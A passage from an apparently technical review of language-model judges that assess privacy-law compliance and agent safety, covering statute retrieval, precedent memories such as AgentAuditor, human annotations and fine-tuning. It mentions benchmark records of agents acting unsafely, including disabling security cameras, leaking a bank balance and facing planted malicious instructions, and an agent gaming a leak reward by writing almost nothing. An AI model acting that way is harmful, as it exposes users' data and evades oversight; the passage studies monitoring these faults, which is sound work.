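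HIPAA may have been different for two reasons. Its court cases average over 300 words and describe concrete people, which gives the search more detail to match than a GDPR item of about 58 words. The restatement also relies on the model's knowledge of the law, which is probably better for a statute from 1996 than for one that came into force in August 2024. Both explanations are conjectures, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the search found the right clause for each law.

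### Supplying the correct rules

To find out whether the errors came from the models or the search, Li and colleagues skipped the search and gave the models the correct flow parameters for each case, first alone and then with the provisions that applied. Adding the provisions consistently raised accuracy, and parameters and provisions together gave higher accuracy than direct prompting, chain of thought or BM25 retrieval.

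The models that did worse with the rules BM25 found could therefore make good use of the right ones, which suggests that the search was the weak step. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary retrieval can mislead a judge by returning irrelevant provisions, and that the benchmark needs a search method designed for it.

But the test probably overstates what a better search could achieve, because the choice of provisions can reveal part of the answer. If a case comes with a HIPAA clause, then HIPAA presumably applies, and if the clause is a prohibition, the verdict is probably "prohibited". A real search also returns provisions that seem relevant but don't apply, which the judge has to reject. A fairer test would mix the correct provisions with several plausible but inapplicable ones, and give every case the same number of provisions, including cases the law doesn't cover. That would measure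 whether the judge can recognize the right rule as well as apply it.

### How retrieved rules mislead a judge

In *Privacy Checklist*, two of the researchers and a law student read 60 of GPT-4's answers on prohibited cases, produced with the fixed-steps prompt and two of the retrieval methods. They sorted the errors into three kinds. In some answers the software couldn't read the verdict, and in others the search had returned irrelevant clauses. The largest group was factual errors, in which GPT-4 misread the case or invented facts about it.

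Retrieved rules reduced the share of factual errors, but irrelevant clauses then caused more than 20 per cent of the errors. GPT-4 tended to stretch the facts to fit whatever clause it was given. As in the prompting tests, it also assumed that conditions the case didn't mention had been met, and a retrieved permission lists conditions it can assume in this way.

Suppose Alice sends Bob's report to his employer "with Bob's consent", and the search finds the authorization clause. The judge will approve the disclosure if it treats this consent as meeting every requirement of a valid authorization.

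HIPAA may add to this bias because it contains far more norms that permit disclosures than norms that forbid them. A search will therefore mostly return clauses that could justify a disclosure, and a judge often has to reject several that almost apply before answering "prohibited". This would explain why BM25 helped Llama-3 recognize lawful disclosures but not unlawful ones, although Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

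*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for judges that apply a written safety policy, tests for a related fault by including distractor rules, which superficially resemble the conversation but aren't supported by what was said. A builder can adapt this idea with little effort by adding a few unrelated clauses to prompts the judge already gets right and counting how many verdicts change.

Newer models still miss violations. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) ran six models in seven configurations on the same 214 HIPAA cases, giving them the flow parameters and the story but not the governing rules. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the answer key on 87.8 per cent of cases, yet it labelled 11 of the 20 violations as permitted. This shows that a newer model's knowledge of the law is not enough to make retrieval unnecessary, although it doesn't show whether the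 right clauses would have helped.

### Better searches

*ContextLens* (Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the BM25 method on stronger models. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 71.2 to 74.3 per cent on the AI Act and fell from 92.2 to 91.2 per cent on the GDPR. The paper also reports results for other models, but two of its tables list the same scores under different model names, so only the GPT-4o-mini figures are usable.

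They also replaced BM25 with LegalBERT, an older language model trained on legal text. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the AI Act dropped to 69.7 per cent, below its score without retrieval, while its accuracy on the GDPR returned to 92.2 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that a search model trained on older law may handle a new statute badly.

Both methods rank each clause separately, which can cause errors when clauses depend on each other. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with an invented regulation that requires controlled records to be deleted within 24 hours. A separate paragraph exempts "Class R" records, which are defined elsewhere as records kept for regulatory audits. When an organization deletes a statutory audit record after 36 hours, the search finds only the deadline, and the judge reports a violation even though the record is exempt.

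Their system first finds a candidate rule, then uses the rule's references and its place in the hierarchy to retrieve the relevant exceptions and definitions. Li and colleagues had already labelled such references in *Privacy Checklist*, but the searches they describe don't follow them.

*GraphCompliance* achieved Matthews correlation coefficients between 0.68 and 0.80 on three tests, outperforming the methods it was compared with. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct labels, and 0 means no better than chance. The tests were matching EU directives to British laws, finding required disclosures in privacy policies and detecting conflicts between contract clauses. None of them involved judging whether a person's conduct in a described case was lawful, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well the method would judge cases in context.

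A builder should also measure whether a search finds every rule a case needs. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) introduces a measure for this, the share of questions for which the top ten results contain every required rule. Ordinary recall can be high while this share is low. For example, if a verdict needs a permission, a definition and an exception, and the search has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each, it finds all three only 51 per cent of the time.

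*UCVE* (Chen, Menachery and colleagues, 2026) uses links between rules to adjust the ranking. If closely linked rules match a document well, the method raises a rule's score even when its wording differs from the document's. It learns which links matter from documents with known answers. On privacy policies, consumer contracts and sustainability reports, it improved recall by an average of 4.3 per cent over ranking by embeddings alone. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether a judge reaches better verdicts with the retrieved obligations. Their collections also contain only 24 to 82 obligations, few enough that a judge could check every one.

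### Checking every rule

A judge that checks the whole law can't miss a clause because of a bad search. *ContextLens* checks the whole law with the same fixed questions it uses to find missing facts. It divides a regulation into its scope, special conditions, common provisions and general principles, and ordinary software combines the model's answers. If the answers conflict, special conditions override common provisions, which override general principles.

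| Model | AI Act, direct → fixed questions | GDPR, direct → fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.7 → 86.6 | 86.9 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 → 88.1 | 92.2 → 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 86.3 | 87.6 → 81.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.0 → 86.3 | 90.4 → 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 → 89.2 | 92.0 → 83.1 |

The large gains on the AI Act are weak evidence of a better grasp of the law, because the test favours the method. *ContextLens* uses the questions and decision rules of the online checker that supplied the correct answers. A model that recovers the original multiple-choice answers from the story will therefore get the official label automatically, which makes the method a good way to copy the checker.

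The GDPR items have no such shortcut, and the three reasoning models lost between 6 and 10 points on them. One cause is that the software returns "prohibited" when the model can't confirm any lawful basis. In one example, Microsoft updates its privacy policy and tells its users. Gemini finds no explicit consent and can't determine whether a contract makes the processing necessary, so the software returns "prohibited" when the correct answer is "permitted". Excluding the 31 cases without any clear basis raised Gemini's accuracy only from 83.1 to 85.1 per cent, so the default explains a small part of the loss.

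Asking about every provision also uses more tokens. For GPT-4o-mini on the GDPR, the average prompt grew from 149 tokens to about 3,000, and the average answer from 69 to 410.

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) translates the entire regulation into a program. GPT-5 writes code for each provision that specifies when the provision applies, what it requires and how it affects other provisions. For each case, the system breaks every legal condition into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers true, false or absent, and the program determines which articles the case violates.

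Kim and colleagues test whether the system correctly identifies which articles were violated, which is harder than giving one verdict for the whole case. They use *PrivaCI-Bench* for the two European laws, and for Korea's Personal Information Protection Act they collected 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator.

| F1 on violated articles | Direct prompting | Best other method | *Code-as-Auditor* |
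|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

With direct prompting, Qwen2.5 found most of the violated articles but wrongly reported violations of many others. On the Korean cases its recall was 87.5 per cent, but only about 18 per cent of the violations it reported were correct, as calculated from its F1. The program lowered recall to 80 per cent and raised the share of correct reports to roughly 42 per cent, a large improvement that still left more than half of them wrong.

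The questions about time and place seem to matter. In one Korean case, an agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A model that judged the case directly noted the disclosure and found no violation. The program checked whether people could find the information at the time and reported a violation.

Writing the law as code moves the risk of error to the translation. A second model reviews GPT-5's code and sends it back for correction, and without this review the code didn't run. Scores levelled off at about ten rounds of revision, and by 14 rounds the F1 on Korean law had fallen by 16 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the review shows the code is well formed, not that it preserves the meaning of the statute. Someone who knows the law would still need to read the code.

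*ContextLens* returns "prohibited" when missing facts keep it from confirming a lawful basis, while *Code-as-Auditor* reports a violation only if the record proves one. The first default suits a hospital deciding whether to release a file, and the second suits a regulator deciding whether to accuse someone. Both systems can list the facts they couldn't establish, so a builder could send those cases to a person instead of relying on the default.

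## Retrieving past cases and human explanations

Some cases have no written rule for a judge to look up. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) describes a community organization that asks an AI agent to email a foundation for a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from its bank records. GPT-5.5 wrote the email and added that the organization had $5,423.15 in its checking account. No obvious law forbids this, and an instruction to share only what the task needs leaves open whether a funder needs the balance. A builder can help the judge by adding similar past cases to its prompt, along with people's decisions and reasons.

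### The case for precedents

*Case Law Grounding* (2023) is modeled on legal systems in which past decisions guide new ones when the written rules are ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting. A person or a language model finds cases that might be relevant, selects the ones that count as precedents and uses them to reach a judgment.

A rule such as "share only what the task needs" has to be interpreted, and a past case shows how people interpreted it. Several cases together can also show how strictly they applied it. People can often decide cases even when they couldn't write down the rule behind their decisions.

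The reasons matter too. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, a court's reasons inform later decision-makers who treat the case as precedent. If people objected to the bank balance because the funder hadn't asked for it, the same objection would apply to a line about staff salaries. If they objected only because the balance made the organization look poor, that objection might not apply to the salaries.

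The main difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. HIPAA lets Alice send Bob's operative report to another doctor who is treating him, but she needs authorization to send it to his employer. Descriptions of the two cases are almost identical, so a search by meaning could easily return one as a precedent for the other. The judge then has to identify the difference that makes the earlier decision irrelevant. Precedents are therefore likely to help least where a clear rule already gives the answer, as in this example.

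### Judging a record of an agent's actions

Most of the evidence on precedents comes from studies in which a language model judges whether an AI agent behaved safely. The model reads a record of the user's instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions, and the result of each action.

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this task with 569 records. In one, a user leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it also turns off the security cameras. Six of the paper's authors annotated the records, agreeing on a label of safe or unsafe for each and describing the risk in the unsafe ones.

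Judges receive one score for their verdicts and another for identifying the risk, since a judge can call a record unsafe for the wrong reason. GPT-4 scores risk identification by comparing the judge's analysis with the human description. On 50 records, its scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three annotators.

GPT-4o had the highest F1 score for verdicts of the 11 models, at 74.5 per cent. Yuan and colleagues compare this with 51 per cent for random guessing, but a judge that called every record unsafe would score 69 per cent. On the 414 records that test for malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment, GPT-4o scored 93 out of 100 for identifying risks in unsafe records but judged only 42 per cent of the safe ones to be safe.

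Yuan and colleagues also added two worked examples to the prompt, both about deleting files from a computer's root directory. GPT-4o's F1 hardly changed, but ChatGPT's fell from 45 to 20 per cent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that two examples can't cover the range of possible risks. Retrieval addresses this by choosing different examples for each record.

### How AgentAuditor finds and uses past cases

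Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, use a single language model to prepare the past cases and to judge new ones. The process has five steps:

1. The model reads every record in a collection and writes a short label for the setting, the type of risk and what the agent did. The program then computes an embedding of the record and of each label.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar records. The record nearest the centre of each group goes into the memory, which holds 24 cases for *R-Judge*.
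3. The model receives each chosen record with its human verdict and writes step-by-step reasoning that leads to that verdict.
4. For a new record, the program finds the eight cases in memory whose full text is closest in meaning. It ranks these by their labels and keeps the top three.
5. The model reads the three cases with their reasoning, then the new record, and gives its verdict.

The ranking in step 4 gives each past case $j$ a score for its similarity to the new record $i$:

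$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_{x} w_x \cos(\mathbf{e}_{x,i},\,\mathbf{e}_{x,j})$$

Here $x$ runs over the three labels, $\mathbf{e}$ is a label's embedding, and $w_x$ is the label's weight. Suppose an agent sends a payslip to the wrong employee. A full-text search might return other payroll tasks, including ones the agent handled well. Comparing the labels can move a case about a misdirected medical letter up the ranking, because the agent made the same kind of mistake.

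People supply only the verdicts in this memory, and the model writes the justifications. The prompt in step 3 instructs the model to treat each verdict as final, so the model will justify wrong verdicts too.

### What the memory added

Luo and colleagues tested ten models on *R-Judge* and on ASSEBench, a new collection of 2,293 records labelled by human experts. Of these, 817 concern security (deliberate attacks) and 1,476 concern safety (harm that arises without an attacker). The table shows results for four of the models on the safety records, first without the memory and then with it.

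| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe records found (recall) | Reports of unsafe conduct that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 67.8 → 90.9% | 47.6 → 91.4% | 87.9 → 91.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5 → 87.3% | 100.0 → 94.3% | 74.7 → 84.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 → 86.9% | 71.5 → 79.2% | 84.1 → 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54.2 → 76.4% | 92.8 → 79.0% | 54.8 → 78.1% |

With the memory, all ten models became more accurate, by about 6 to 23 percentage points. Gemini had missed more than half of the unsafe records and now found most of them, while Claude and Llama, which had raised too many false alarms, raised fewer. Both changes are consistent with the precedents showing the models what people consider unsafe.

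Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by relabelling the ambiguous safety records under a strict standard and a lenient one. In one record, a user asks how to get around a filter that blocks pirated films, and the agent refuses to provide links but explains what VPNs do. This record is labelled "unsafe" under the strict standard and "safe" under the lenient one. With a memory built from each version, Gemini's accuracy rose from 68.0 to 91.3 per cent under the strict standard and from 82.6 to 91.4 per cent under the lenient one.

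But this doesn't show that precedents work better than rules. Without the memory, the models received the general prompt from *R-Judge*, a question about whether the actions were safe that doesn't include either standard. Adding a sentence such as "if harm is plausible, answer unsafe" to that prompt might have produced much of the gain. A researcher could test this by comparing the written standard alone, the past cases alone and both together.

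A newer model doesn't seem to remove the need for a case memory. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports an F1 of 78.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the safety records without a case memory, while the much older Gemini 2.0 reached 91.6 per cent with one. Comparisons between papers are rough, however. Luo and colleagues report an F1 of 78 per cent on *R-Judge* for Llama Guard 3, a small safety model from Meta, while *StepGuard* (2026) reports 10.5 per cent for the same model.

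*Workerville* (2026), a later study of agent safety in organizations, adopts the design and retrieves the three most similar human-reviewed cases for each verdict. Its three judges have different definitions of what to detect and separate memories of 241, 238 and 477 cases.

### Which parts of the method matter

Luo and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system and ran Gemini on *R-Judge* again.

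| Cases shown to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The three best matches | 96.1% |
| Three matches chosen by full text, without the labels | 94.1% |
| The matches ranked fourth to sixth | 91.3% |
| Three random cases from the memory | 82.8% |
| All the cases in the memory | 72.0% |

Searching for relevant cases accounts for most of the gain, and the labels add only two points. The judge was less accurate when shown every case in the memory than when shown none, perhaps because most of the cases were irrelevant.

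The paper also concludes that past cases need written reasoning to be useful, but the evidence for this appears to contain copying errors. Gemini's F1, recall and accuracy with reasoning but no cases are identical to GPT-4.1's without the memory, to two decimal places, and its scores with cases but no reasoning are identical to DeepSeek V3's in the same way. The figures for random cases also reappear in a separate test in which a third of the memory was deliberately corrupted. The overall gain doesn't depend on these figures, since it appears across ten models and several data sets, but the value of the written reasoning remains unproven.

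The result also depends heavily on how the program picks the 24 cases. With two other common clustering methods that also chose 24, accuracy was about 87 per cent instead of 96. Luo and colleagues say they set several parameters by trial and error. If they did this on the test records, the same settings would probably be less than 96 per cent accurate on new records.

### What "human-level" means

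Luo and colleagues claim that Gemini with the memory reaches human-level accuracy. They asked experts who hadn't helped build ASSEBench to label 50 records from each of six data sets without discussing them with each other. The table compares the experts' average accuracy with the judge's.

| Data set | Average expert | Judge with memory |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| AgentHarm | 99.3% | 99.4% |
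| ASSEBench, security | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| AgentSecurityBench | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| ASSEBench, safety | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| AgentSafetyBench | 93.3% | 89.1% |

The judge matched or slightly beat the average expert on two sets, came within about a point on a third set, and was three to four points behind on the other three. AgentHarm is an easy test of judgment because its agents often refuse harmful requests.

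The experts labelled only a sample of each set, while the judge was scored on the full sets. With 50 records, a three-point gap could depend on which records the researchers drew. The correct answers also came from people who could discuss difficult cases, which the experts in this comparison couldn't do. "Human-level" therefore means that, on some of the sets, the judge was about as accurate as one expert working alone. That is still a strong result for a model that was right on only 68 per cent of the safety records without the memory.

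### Overlap and poor matches

The memory for each test comes from the test set itself. Luo and colleagues write that they left the memory cases out of the scoring, but their percentages suggest that they included them. Accuracies of 81.21 and 96.10 per cent on *R-Judge* correspond to 458 and 542 correct verdicts out of all 564 records they used. No whole number of correct verdicts out of the 540 records outside the memory gives 81.21 per cent. The effect on accuracy is small. Even if the judge got all 24 memory cases right because it saw their labels, its accuracy on the rest would be 95.9 per cent instead of 96.10.

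Near-duplicates are a bigger concern. The version of AgentHarm that Luo and colleagues used has 176 tasks, all variations on 44 basic ones, so a case in the memory may be another version of the case under test. In *R-Judge*, 414 of the 569 records come from a single earlier benchmark. The clustering also uses every test record to choose which cases to keep, which wouldn't be possible in deployment because future cases are unknown.

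A fairer test takes the memory from a different collection. With a memory built from *R-Judge*, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.8 to 86.1 per cent on ASSEBench's safety records and from 72.3 to 85.1 per cent on its security records. With a memory built from each set's own cases, it reached 90.9 and 93.2 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore remained, but the collections aren't fully independent, because ASSEBench draws on AgentSafetyBench, which borrowed some of its material from *R-Judge*.

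Mislabelled precedents do more damage than distant ones. When Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of 6 of the 24 cases, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 83.3 per cent, which removed about six-sevenths of the gain from the memory. With half of the labels wrong, the judge did worse than with no memory. They describe the method as robust because it still helped with a quarter of the labels wrong, but a builder would be safer having two people check every case before it goes into the memory, which is practical when there are only a few dozen. Checking matters even more if the judge stores its own verdicts as new precedents, since one mistake could lead to others. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes an earlier judge whose memory brought limited benefit and may have spread errors.

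None of these experiments tests the problem illustrated by Alice's two disclosures, where the most similar stored case is misleading because one decisive fact differs. A builder could test this by putting only the lawful disclosure in the memory, giving the judge the unlawful one, and checking whether the judge copies the earlier verdict.

### Human explanations of the same scenario

*PrivacyAlign* uses explanations written by people. Tamber and colleagues used language models to generate 1,350 scenarios like the grant request, each with two possible messages from an agent. They then recruited 599 people through an online service, who produced 3,516 annotations. The annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the better message and explained why.

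The annotators agreed moderately about leaks, with a kappa of 0.56, but hardly at all about omissions, with a kappa of 0.12. One reason is that they saw only the two messages and a short account of the scenario. They didn't see everything the agent had found, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message included the missing fact.

Tamber and colleagues then asked four models to judge new messages written for the 200 test scenarios. When the models also saw the two original messages and what people had written about them, average agreement between pairs of models rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. The models became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because models given the same notes will tend to agree even if the notes are mistaken.

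A smaller test compares the judges with labels that the researchers assigned carefully to 60 messages from 30 scenarios.

| Human annotations shown to the judge | Kappa on leaks | Kappa on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Those on the other message only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Those on both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Annotators' majority verdict, with no model | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The last increase for the judges is the least informative, because they could read what people had said about the same message they were judging. Tamber and colleagues consider the second row closer to real use. In that row, all four judges improved on leaks, but two did slightly worse on omissions. The gain on leaks is probably real, though 60 messages are too few to measure it precisely.

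Even the second row assumes that people have annotated another response to the same request. This is practical for a benchmark, where every new model answers the same 200 requests and the annotations can be reused. A deployed assistant receives new requests with no annotated responses, so its builder would have to find annotations on a similar scenario, as *AgentAuditor* does with its past cases. The experiments in *PrivacyAlign* don't test how well that works.

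### Using the judge as a reward

The same requests also come up repeatedly in training, so Tamber and colleagues used a judge with human annotations to train small agents. The agent writes four messages for each request. The judge compares every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the message it reads first, and gives a score from −2 to +2. With $s_{ij}$ as the average score of message $i$ against message $j$, the reward is

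$$r_i=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}$$

An agent could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing, so the researchers subtract up to 4 points from a message if its word count is less than half the average of the two original messages.

They compared this reward with two others. One checks each message for listed strings that it should or shouldn't contain. The other comes from a model trained on the human annotations but not given them when it scores a message. The table gives the percentage of test messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

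| Agent | Before training | String matching | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9 | 24.1 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 19.1 | 21.9 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

The judge with annotations did best for all three agents. It cut Nemotron's leaks from 56.1 to 28.6 per cent of messages, and omissions fell slightly. The trained reward model cut leaks to 27.8 per cent but raised omissions from 53.4 to 62.4 per cent. It learned from people's preferences and leak labels but not from their omission labels or written reasons, which may explain the rise in omissions. Because of this difference, comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the benefit of showing annotations to the judge.

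Removing the annotations provides better evidence. The judge in each case was a frozen copy of the small model that the researchers were training. Without the annotations, it judged so poorly that training with it made the agent worse. However, the final scores come from two larger models that also read human annotations for the test scenarios, so the result shows that the agents moved closer to these annotators' views, which other people may not share.

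### Whose decisions count

Precedents from one group may be a poor guide to what another group would accept. The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* lived in more than 20 countries but were all fluent in English, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that this sample doesn't represent users worldwide. Even within this group, two people judging the same message disagreed about 22 per cent of the time on whether it contained a leak. A majority verdict hides this disagreement. *PrivacyAlign* keeps some of it by showing the judge each person's annotation separately, but the judge must still give one answer.

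An assistant that serves one person could use that person's past decisions. *CIDER* (2026) tests this with 14,850 annotations from 169 people about what they would disclose in different situations. Adding such personal information to the prompt improved models' predictions, but it could also unbalance their error rates, so builders should count wrongly approved and wrongly blocked disclosures separately.

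## Fine-tuning a judge on legal cases

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas retrieved rules and precedents help a judge only while they are in its prompt. Two projects describe their training methods for privacy law in enough detail to follow. *GoldCoin* (2024) turned HIPAA's clauses into training stories. *Context Reasoner* (2025) trained a small model to copy a large model's reasoning, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. Both report large gains, but most of *GoldCoin*'s gain on compliance comes from fewer false alarms, and most of *Context Reasoner*'s comes from a single law.

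### Turning clauses into stories

Fan and colleagues had too few real HIPAA cases to train on, so they generated some from the 309 norms that permit or forbid a flow. For each norm, GPT-4 writes several stories in which that norm decides the outcome. It also answers questions about each story, such as who sent what to whom, which clause applies and what the verdict is. Software uses these answers to select one story per norm:

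1. It drops a story if the answers lack the information type, or the identity or role of the sender, recipient or subject.
2. It drops a story if GPT-4 names a different clause from the one it started with.
3. It drops a story if GPT-4 says that HIPAA doesn't apply, or gives a verdict that contradicts the norm.
4. It ranks the remaining stories by ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share, and keeps one.

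Suppose GPT-4 starts from the clause that lets Alice give Bob his own report, but writes a story in which she sends it to his insurer. GPT-4 would probably then cite a clause about payment, and the second filter would remove the story. Fan and colleagues say that in the last step they keep the story with the highest ROUGE-L score to ensure diversity, but a high score normally means that a text resembles the others, so they may have meant the lowest score.

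The training examples teach the model to work in steps. For applicability, it lists the sender, recipient, subject, their roles and the type of information, then answers "applicable" or "not applicable". For compliance, it also lists the purpose, the request, the consent and the sender's beliefs. It then gives the number and text of the governing clause and answers "permit" or "forbid".

Fan and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which makes training cheaper by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Generating the data cost about $100, and the training ran on one GPU.

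### Fewer false alarms, but few extra violations

The compliance test uses the 107 real HIPAA cases, and the applicability test adds 107 cases to which HIPAA does not apply. The table gives accuracy before training and after three kinds of training: on the text of the law, on cases with only a verdict, and on cases with the full steps.

| Model and task | Untrained | Law text | Verdict only | Full steps |
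|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B, applicability | 55.6% | 44.9% | 63.6% | 68.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, applicability | 72.9% | 74.3% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| Mistral 7B, applicability | 89.3% | 86.0% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, applicability | 91.1% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| MPT 7B, compliance | 46.7% | 39.3% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, compliance | 56.1% | 43.0% | 62.6% | 79.4% |
| Mistral 7B, compliance | 50.5% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
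| Llama-2 13B, compliance | 65.4% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 76.6% |

Training with the full steps gave the best result in every row. On applicability, Llama-2 13B made one error in 214 cases, although the inapplicable cases may be recognizable by their style. After verdict-only training, three of the four models rejected every inapplicable case but still missed between 9 and 73 per cent of the applicable ones, which fits that suspicion.

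On compliance, none of the four trained models reached the 81.3 per cent accuracy that a judge would get by always answering "permitted". That baseline is based on 87 permitted and 20 prohibited cases. Every recall in the paper corresponds to a whole number of cases under those counts, and the sample output in Fan and colleagues' code repository gives the same totals.

The trained models do, however, beat the baseline on macro-F1. The counts below follow from the published recalls.

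| Compliance, before → after training | Permitted cases judged correctly (of 87) | Violations found (of 20) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 42 → 64 | 8 → 10 | 40.8 → 58.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 52 → 80 | 8 → 5 | 47.1 → 59.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 36 → 68 | 18 → 13 | 49.0 → 67.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 59 → 72 | 11 → 10 | 56.7 → 64.8% |
| Always "permitted" | 87 | 0 | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning made all four models much better at recognizing lawful disclosures, but three of them found fewer violations than before. The most accurate model, Llama-2 7B, found only 5 of the 20 violations, the fewest of the four.

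Balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, rose for every model, by between 5 and 18 points. This suggests that training improved the models' ability to tell violations from permitted cases. If they had only become more likely to answer "permit", their losses on violations would have cancelled out their gains on permitted cases. With 20 violations, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

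GPT-4, the best general-purpose model of the time, had a slightly higher macro-F1 than the best fine-tuned model when it followed the same steps without fine-tuning. It reached 67.7 per cent, finding 15 violations and judging 65 permitted cases correctly.

### Why violations stayed hard

Class imbalance does not seem to explain the missed violations, although the training set contains 269 permitted stories and only 40 prohibited ones. Fan and colleagues generated ten stories for each forbidding norm and sampled 269 of them to make the classes equal, but this made little difference. The F1 on prohibited cases fell from 50.0 to 45.8 per cent for Mistral and rose from 44.4 to 45.5 per cent for Llama-2 13B. Mistral also called 68 of the 107 test cases prohibited after verdict-only training on the same uneven mix of cases.

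A more likely cause, though nobody has tested it, is that the training set lacks the most common kind of violation. Each prohibited story breaks an explicit ban, such as the one on selling patients' records. But under HIPAA a disclosure is also unlawful when no permission covers it, as when Alice sends Bob's report to his employer. Such disclosures are prohibited under Fan and colleagues' instructions for labelling the real cases. The judge is therefore tested on them without having been trained on any, and more stories about the same 40 bans wouldn't help. A builder could write the missing cases by removing from a permitted story the fact that made the disclosure lawful, such as the patient's signature.

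Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each norm in isolation, although real cases often depend on several that refer to one another.

### Training on the text of the law

Training a judge on the statute without the stories would be much simpler. Fan and colleagues tried this by giving the models the number of each clause and training them to recite its contents.

On compliance, accuracy fell by 7 points for MPT and 13 for Llama-2 7B after the training. It rose by about 3 points for the other two models, but Mistral's gain is misleading because it labelled more lawful disclosures as permitted while detecting only 6 violations, down from 18. Its macro-F1 therefore fell from 49.0 to 43.2 per cent. Llama-2 7B labelled most lawful disclosures as prohibited.

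A model can learn to recite 164.502(a)(1)(i), which reads "To the individual", without learning to apply it to a surgeon and her patient. However, the experiment tests only recitation on four small models, so it provides little evidence about a model that reads the statute alongside commentary and court decisions.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

The step-by-step prompt alone doesn't explain the gains. Models given the same prompt without fine-tuning scored between 48.6 and 67.3 per cent on compliance, only 1 to 7 points above their scores with a plain prompt.

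Removing the filters lowered the scores only slightly. The table shows how much macro-F1 the two strongest models lost when Fan and colleagues left out one part of the selection.

| Part left out | Llama-2 13B, applicability | Llama-2 13B, compliance | Mistral 7B, applicability | Mistral 7B, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for missing facts | −3.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Check for the right clause | −1.9 | −3.5 | −1.7 | −3.6 |
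| Check for the right verdict | −5.0 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −3.9 |
| Ranking for variety | −3.9 | −2.5 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| All four | −6.5 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −5.1 |

A loss of two or three points on 107 cases could be due to chance, but every change lowered all four models' scores, so a small real effect is likely. The check on the verdict seems to matter most. Even without any filters, Mistral's compliance macro-F1 was 61.9 per cent, 13 points above its score before training, so most of the benefit comes from training on cases rather than from the filters.

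Fan and colleagues also trained and tested the models without the step that lists the flow parameters. With that step, the models cited the correct norm in 5 to 10 more of the 107 cases, and macro-F1 on compliance was 3 to 6 points higher. These results support contextual integrity better than the prompting experiments do, because here the steps include naming the sender, recipient and subject.

In the same experiment, Llama-2 13B gave the correct verdict in 82 cases but cited the correct norm in only 57, so at least 25 of its correct verdicts came with the wrong norm. For Llama-2 7B, the number is at least 35. Some of those citations may be defensible, since a real case refers to more than four provisions on average. Still, anyone who plans to use the judge's citations as well as its verdicts should check the citations separately.

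### Copying reasoning, then rewarding verdicts

*GoldCoin*'s examples contain a list of facts and a clause, but no reasoning connecting them. Hu and colleagues wanted the model to learn the reasoning too. They took the HIPAA, GDPR and AI Act cases from *PrivaCI-Bench* and asked DeepSeek R1 whether the law in question permitted each case, prohibited it or didn't apply. A checker kept answers that were relevant and reached the correct verdict. Each training example contains R1's reasoning, the flow parameters and the conclusion.

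Their main model starts from OpenThinker-7B. This is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that another team had already trained on 114,000 examples of R1's reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues first trained it to imitate the legal examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the weights $\theta$ change to maximize the average reward:

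$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\ a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\,[R(s,a)], \qquad R(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verdict is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

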